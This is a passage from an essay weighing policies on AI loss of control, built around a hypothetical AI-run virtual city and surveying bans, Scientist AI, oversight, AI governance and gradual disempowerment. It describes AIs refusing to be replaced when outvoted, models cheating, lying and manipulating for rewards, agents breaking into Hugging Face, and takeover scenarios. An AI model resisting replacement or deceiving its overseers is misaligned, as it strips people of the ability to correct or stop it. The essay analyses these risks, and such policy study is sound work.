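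AIs running separate universes could all fail in the same way, even if the walls between the universes were perfect. Suppose a million people have a universe each, and each AI has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. About 10,000 people would suffer that year. If the AIs were instead copies of one model, with a 1 percent chance of all failing together, everyone would suffer in about one year out of 100 and nobody would in the other years. The expected number of victims is the same, but if everyone had moved into a personal universe, a shared failure would harm all of humanity at once.

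Separate universes would also make it harder for people to resist together. Inhabitants of the shared city can at least try to compare what they have seen, but someone whose universe contains only herself and artificial characters has no other people to ask.

### Control, or trust in a ruler

Suppose the inhabitants vote to replace the AI with an older, less capable one, and the AI is 99.9 percent sure they will regret it.

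Nayebi's AI would hand over the city if its builders had succeeded in making deference its highest goal. The AI from the off-switch game would refuse. With the same payoffs as for the fish market, it would accept the vote only if it thought the voters had less than a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong. It might be right to refuse, and the inhabitants might be happier as a result, but their ruler would consult them only when it found their opinions useful. In Slepnev's world, the vote would have no effect unless the original rules allowed for it. Yampolskiy's AI could give each voter a universe in which she seemed to have replaced it, so it would have to understand whether she wanted to replace it or just to feel that she had.

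Only the first of these gives humans control, in the sense that they could stop the AI when it would choose to continue. People could still live well under the others, and they already trust pilots and surgeons whose work they can't judge. But passengers and patients can turn to courts and other experts, and airlines can dismiss a pilot. The inhabitants would have no comparable recourse against an AI that no one could replace, even if it ruled kindly.

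Corrigibility also requires trust, though less of it. Because the inhabitants can correct the AI's mistakes, they don't have to trust its judgement about what is good for them, but they do have to trust it to step down when told to, and no drill can prove that it will. If they vote to remove it and it refuses, they will need operators who can still cut the power without causing unacceptable harm.

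## How the loss-of-control debate divides the options

One option is not to build a superintelligence, so that the inhabitants would never have to remove one. Whether that is the right choice depends largely on the four premises of the argument from superior capability: the capability gap would be vast, the AI would have goals that human control obstructs, a vast gap would let the AI defeat whatever people did, and a single failure might be permanent. People draw five different policies from the argument.

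| Policy | What its supporters think of the argument |
|---|---|
| Don't build a superintelligence | All four premises are true, or nobody has shown that they are false |
| Build only limited systems | The argument works for AIs that pursue goals, so build AIs that don't (premise 2) |
| Build it and keep control | People can find safeguards that a far more capable AI can't defeat (premise 3) |
| Align it and let it govern | The argument works, but losing control needn't be bad |
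| Leave it out of policy for now | No such gap is coming soon, if ever (premise 1) |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though they were improving at some of them, such as working autonomously. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident makes that judgement less reassuring but doesn't refute it, because people contained the agents.

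The AI researcher Paul Christiano co-wrote both the debate proposal and the diamond-in-the-vault problem. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Because a takeover involves losing control, the chance of losing control would be at least as high.

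### Not building it

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all four premises and want a worldwide halt. If people can't learn by trial and error from an AI that could kill them, more careful companies won't solve the problem.

Other supporters of a ban rely on a weaker claim. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a ban on the ground that no technical means of keeping control is in sight. This claim is about what people know today, so it could be true even if somebody finds a solution in thirty years.

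The best-known call for a ban is also conditional. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it controllable, and the public strongly supports it. It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the first people to sign included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Russell also signed, and wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

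Someone could sign while quite unsure about every premise. The length of the prohibition would depend on what scientists were willing to call controllable. It would probably never end if they demanded the complete certainty Yampolskiy wants, but it might end after some decades of research if they accepted the standard people apply to aircraft.

The demand for public support is separate from the question of safety, because people could refuse a superintelligence that every engineer thought safe. For the harbour city, it isn't obvious whose support should count. The future inhabitants have the most to lose, but an AI that escaped from the city could harm people who had never visited it, so the inhabitants' consent wouldn't be enough.

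A ban on superintelligence also wouldn't ban AI-run cities. A company could open one with an AI that fell well short of the legal definition and upgrade it every year, so someone would have to notice when it met the definition. And an AI with all five powers over the city could block its inhabitants' messages and exits even if it were no smarter than they were, so a law based only on intelligence wouldn't cover all of the danger.

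The usual objection to banning superintelligence is that another country will build it first. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, accepts in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a national ban is not enough. He wants governments to combine bans at home with agreements to prevent and deter development elsewhere. If superintelligence is as uncontrollable as he thinks, no country would benefit from building it first, and a government that believed this would have a selfish reason to join such an agreement. But one that thought it could control the AI would have a reason to cheat. Whether governments agree that superintelligence is uncontrollable therefore matters for enforcing a treaty as well as for signing one.

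### Building only limited systems

Bengio and several colleagues proposed a different solution in 2025, which they call Scientist AI. It would form theories about the world from what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without trying to achieve anything. An AI with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off, so premise 2 would be false by design. Scientist AI could also check the actions of AIs that do have goals, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the chance was too high. The researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 listed this use among their priorities.

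This proposal suits a virtual world rather well. Ordinary programs could run the tides, the doors and the post. If the council wanted to widen the main square, it could ask the Scientist AI what would happen. The AI might predict that attendance at public meetings would probably fall by a fifth, but it would have no preference about the outcome. People would make the decision, and a programmer would carry it out. The city's weather and characters would be less interesting than if a superintelligence ran them, but its inhabitants would keep the power to change it.

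The difficulty is keeping the AI limited, because the city could end up with a superintelligent agent that no one built on purpose. Suppose the council gets tired of asking about one change at a time. It asks which of 10,000 possible changes would attract the most visitors, and has a program carry out the answer every night. The Scientist AI still only answers questions, but together with the program it forms a system that acts to attract visitors and will block public meetings if they put visitors off.

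The council would also have to set the guard's risk limit carefully. If the guard allows any change with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, and the city makes 10,000 changes a day, it could let through almost one serious harm a day on average. The council would have to limit the total risk over a year, which would mean refusing many changes that were probably safe.

A related proposal targets premise 1 by limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs without human involvement. This is the most likely way for a vast gap to open quickly. Three organisations urged governments to set such limits in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which they published during the UN General Assembly in September.

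### Building it and keeping control

People who want to build a superintelligence and stay in charge of it have to reject premise 3. They usually hope to keep control through scalable oversight, in which other machines help people check what the AI does.

Christiano has worked on such methods for years, but his lectures give reasons to doubt this policy. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He says no available fix is reliable yet. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

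He doesn't conclude that control is impossible. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and institutions to slow down more sharply later, when it matters more. This is a sensible version of the policy, but it doesn't justify developers carrying on as they are.

For the city, it would mean opening in stages. The builders could at first admit only visitors, who would be in the least danger. Residents might come years later, once the nurses, the recorders and the second AI had caught some real faults. Uploaded people would come last, and only if their minds ran on separate computers. A clean record wouldn't prove much, but this order would at least postpone the worst consequences until people knew more.

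Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, objects that control is the wrong thing to focus on. An entirely obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it served a dictator or a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to acquire weapons that would kill nearly everyone. He thinks the basic issue is how much power the AI confers on its user or on itself.

He is right that keeping control isn't enough. If the operators had perfect control of the city's AI, a company would hold all five powers over a million people, and the AI would use them on its behalf without tiring. The company could show each resident a different version of the same election. It therefore matters who controls the AI, but this doesn't justify wanting an AI that no one can stop. Making the operators answer to the inhabitants would give some protection against both abuse by the company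 and loss of control over the AI.

### Letting it govern

Some people accept the whole argument and ask how humans could live well afterwards. An economist who has written about coexistence with superintelligence thinks it is completely unrealistic to hope to control one. On this view, humans would be useful to it for a while but would have nothing to offer once it had enough robots. They could then live safely only if it valued them for their own sake.

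The economist's endorsement is lukewarm. He points out that even a caring AI would decide how much each person received and perhaps how many people there were. He would rather wait until researchers know how to align such an AI, and he thinks building one makes sense only if it is likely enough to be friendly and the benefits would be large enough if it were.

Suppose the present world is worth 1, a world with a friendly superintelligence is worth 10, and a world with an unfriendly one is worth 0. Building is then better than never building if the chance of a friendly one is above 10 percent. At 50 percent, building now is worth 5. But if twenty years of research would raise the chance to 90 percent, waiting is worth 9, minus whatever people would lose in those years, which someone dying of cancer may consider a great deal. So even when building is better than never building, waiting first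 may be better than building now. People who argue for building superintelligence because of its benefits often leave out the option of waiting.

In the city, this policy would mean deliberately choosing a kind AI as its ruler. The builders wouldn't need to put a stop button in the square, and they could spend that money on getting the AI's goals right.

The economist also raises a problem for his own position. He thinks humanity's deepest wants include control over its own future. If so, an AI that governed people would not be fully aligned, because giving them what they wanted would mean leaving them in charge. A defender could reply that people want control mainly because it gets them food, safety and health, and would miss it less if they had these anyway. That is probably true of some people, but the others would have nowhere to go if they found out too late that they wanted control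 for its own sake.

### Treating it as too remote

Many people think policy should deal with dangers that already exist. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote in November 2026 that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the authoritarians who control the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that intelligence is not the same as power leads to a milder version of this view, that ordinary regulation and engineering can handle AI as it spreads.

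On this view, the problem is the company that owns the city. Regulators should protect the inhabitants' privacy, stop the company manipulating them, and make sure they can keep their friends and belongings if they move elsewhere. Much of this would also help against a superintelligence, and inhabitants would benefit from a right to leave and from records that the company can't alter, whoever runs the city.

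The policies differ on what they let the builders hand over to an AI. If superintelligence is a fantasy, letting an AI manage the feeding pumps does little harm. But even someone who thinks superintelligence is several decades away has reason to care how the city is designed now, because a city is slow to rebuild. A woman who moves in at thirty may still be there at seventy, when the AI is on its fortieth upgrade and nobody remembers how to work the pumps by hand.

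Sceptics often ask for a detailed, plausible account of how a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. Nielsen gives three reasons why this is hard to supply. Any route that people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing warning would probably change what people did, and so prevent what it predicted. And anyone who thought of a workable route would be wise not to publish it. These reasons would apply just as well if the danger were imaginary, so the scarcity of detailed scenarios is weak evidence for either side.

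### Losing influence without a struggle

Most of these policies are designed for an AI that might resist. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence even if no AI resists, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Economies, cultures and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to work, take part, pay taxes and fight. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to act on what people want.

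This is passive loss of control across a whole society. It doesn't depend on premises 2 or 3. It also doesn't require superintelligence, only AIs that are better value for money than people at most jobs, so a ban on superintelligence might not prevent it.

Humans could lose control faster in an AI-run virtual world than in the physical one, because work, friendship and government would all move to the same place. Suppose that when a virtual city opens, its human inhabitants' work earns 80 percent of its income. They design buildings, teach and perform, and if they all went on strike, the city would soon run out of money. Twenty years later, AI designers and performers have taken most of the customers, and the inhabitants' share is 2 percent. They live comfortably on an allowance, but a strike would now cost the city almost nothing.

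A ferry pilot who lost her job has made friends with an artificial neighbour who is never busy, and she sees less of the other pilots. She isn't lonely, but if the allowance were cut, she would hardly know whom to ask for help. The council has also found that the AI's proposals are usually better than its own. Members at first read them closely, then read only the summaries, and eventually debated only the festival programme. Each of these steps was popular, and nobody would describe any of them as the moment when people lost control.

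The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a coalition that included Bengio called for strict bans on AI designed to replace human relationships, along with off switches and a halt to the race for superintelligence. Such a ban might keep the most seductive AI characters out of the virtual world, but it would be hard to apply to a character who was designed as a ferry guide and turned out to be good company.

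The main criticism of gradual disempowerment is that it assumes people will be oddly passive. If the AIs are aligned, each person will have an excellent adviser that can warn her about what is happening and help her prevent it. People can also keep influence without being economically useful, as pensioners do by voting and owning property.

Supporters reply that good advice doesn't solve a coordination problem. The pilot's adviser might tell her that the city would be better if everyone hired human pilots, but she can't make everyone do so, and a ferry company will go bankrupt if it is the only one that hires them. Pensioners are also a less comforting example than they seem, because they live in societies that still depend on working people, many of whom are their children.

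The criticism is stronger against the claim that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, the ability to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain control.

The city could test whether people were still able to run it without the AI. For one week a year, people could pilot the ferries and the council could govern without the AI's proposals. The ferries would run late and the council would make some poor decisions. But if one year people couldn't manage at all, they would know they had become dependent on the AI, and they might still have time to reverse it. Unlike a stop-button drill, this tests the people, so an AI that was cooperating only until it had a chance to resist couldn't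 pass it for them, provided the operators really disconnected it.

### What developers and governments did in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, people building the most capable AI said openly that they might not be able to control the systems that came next. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing to remove the threat. His claim is too strong if researchers would use the extra time to make progress on control, but he is right that slowing down doesn't help otherwise.

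On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he thinks AI models now lack specialised know-how, "plumbing and experimentation", rather than intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans. Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, noted that the proof had not been checked.

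Wang seems to accept premises 1 and 3, at least for an extreme enough AI. He also rejects letting it govern. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and he called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable. The remaining options are a ban, limited systems, or some constrained form of self-improvement, and he didn't choose between them. He said that Meta had delayed its model Muse for months over safety, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had urged every lab to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should force it to.

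American politicians were divided. In September Trump dismissed the need for guardrails, writing that AI needed only a strong and smart president. His vice president, J.D. Vance, told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. In October Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had set up a task force on superintelligence, a technology he thought could bring enormous benefits and serious risks, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026).

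In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead talked about ensuring human control "at every level" of AI development. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the country's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could exceed people's ability to oversee and control it.

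In September, world leaders at the UN had also called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this but wanted practical solutions. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign an AI agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.
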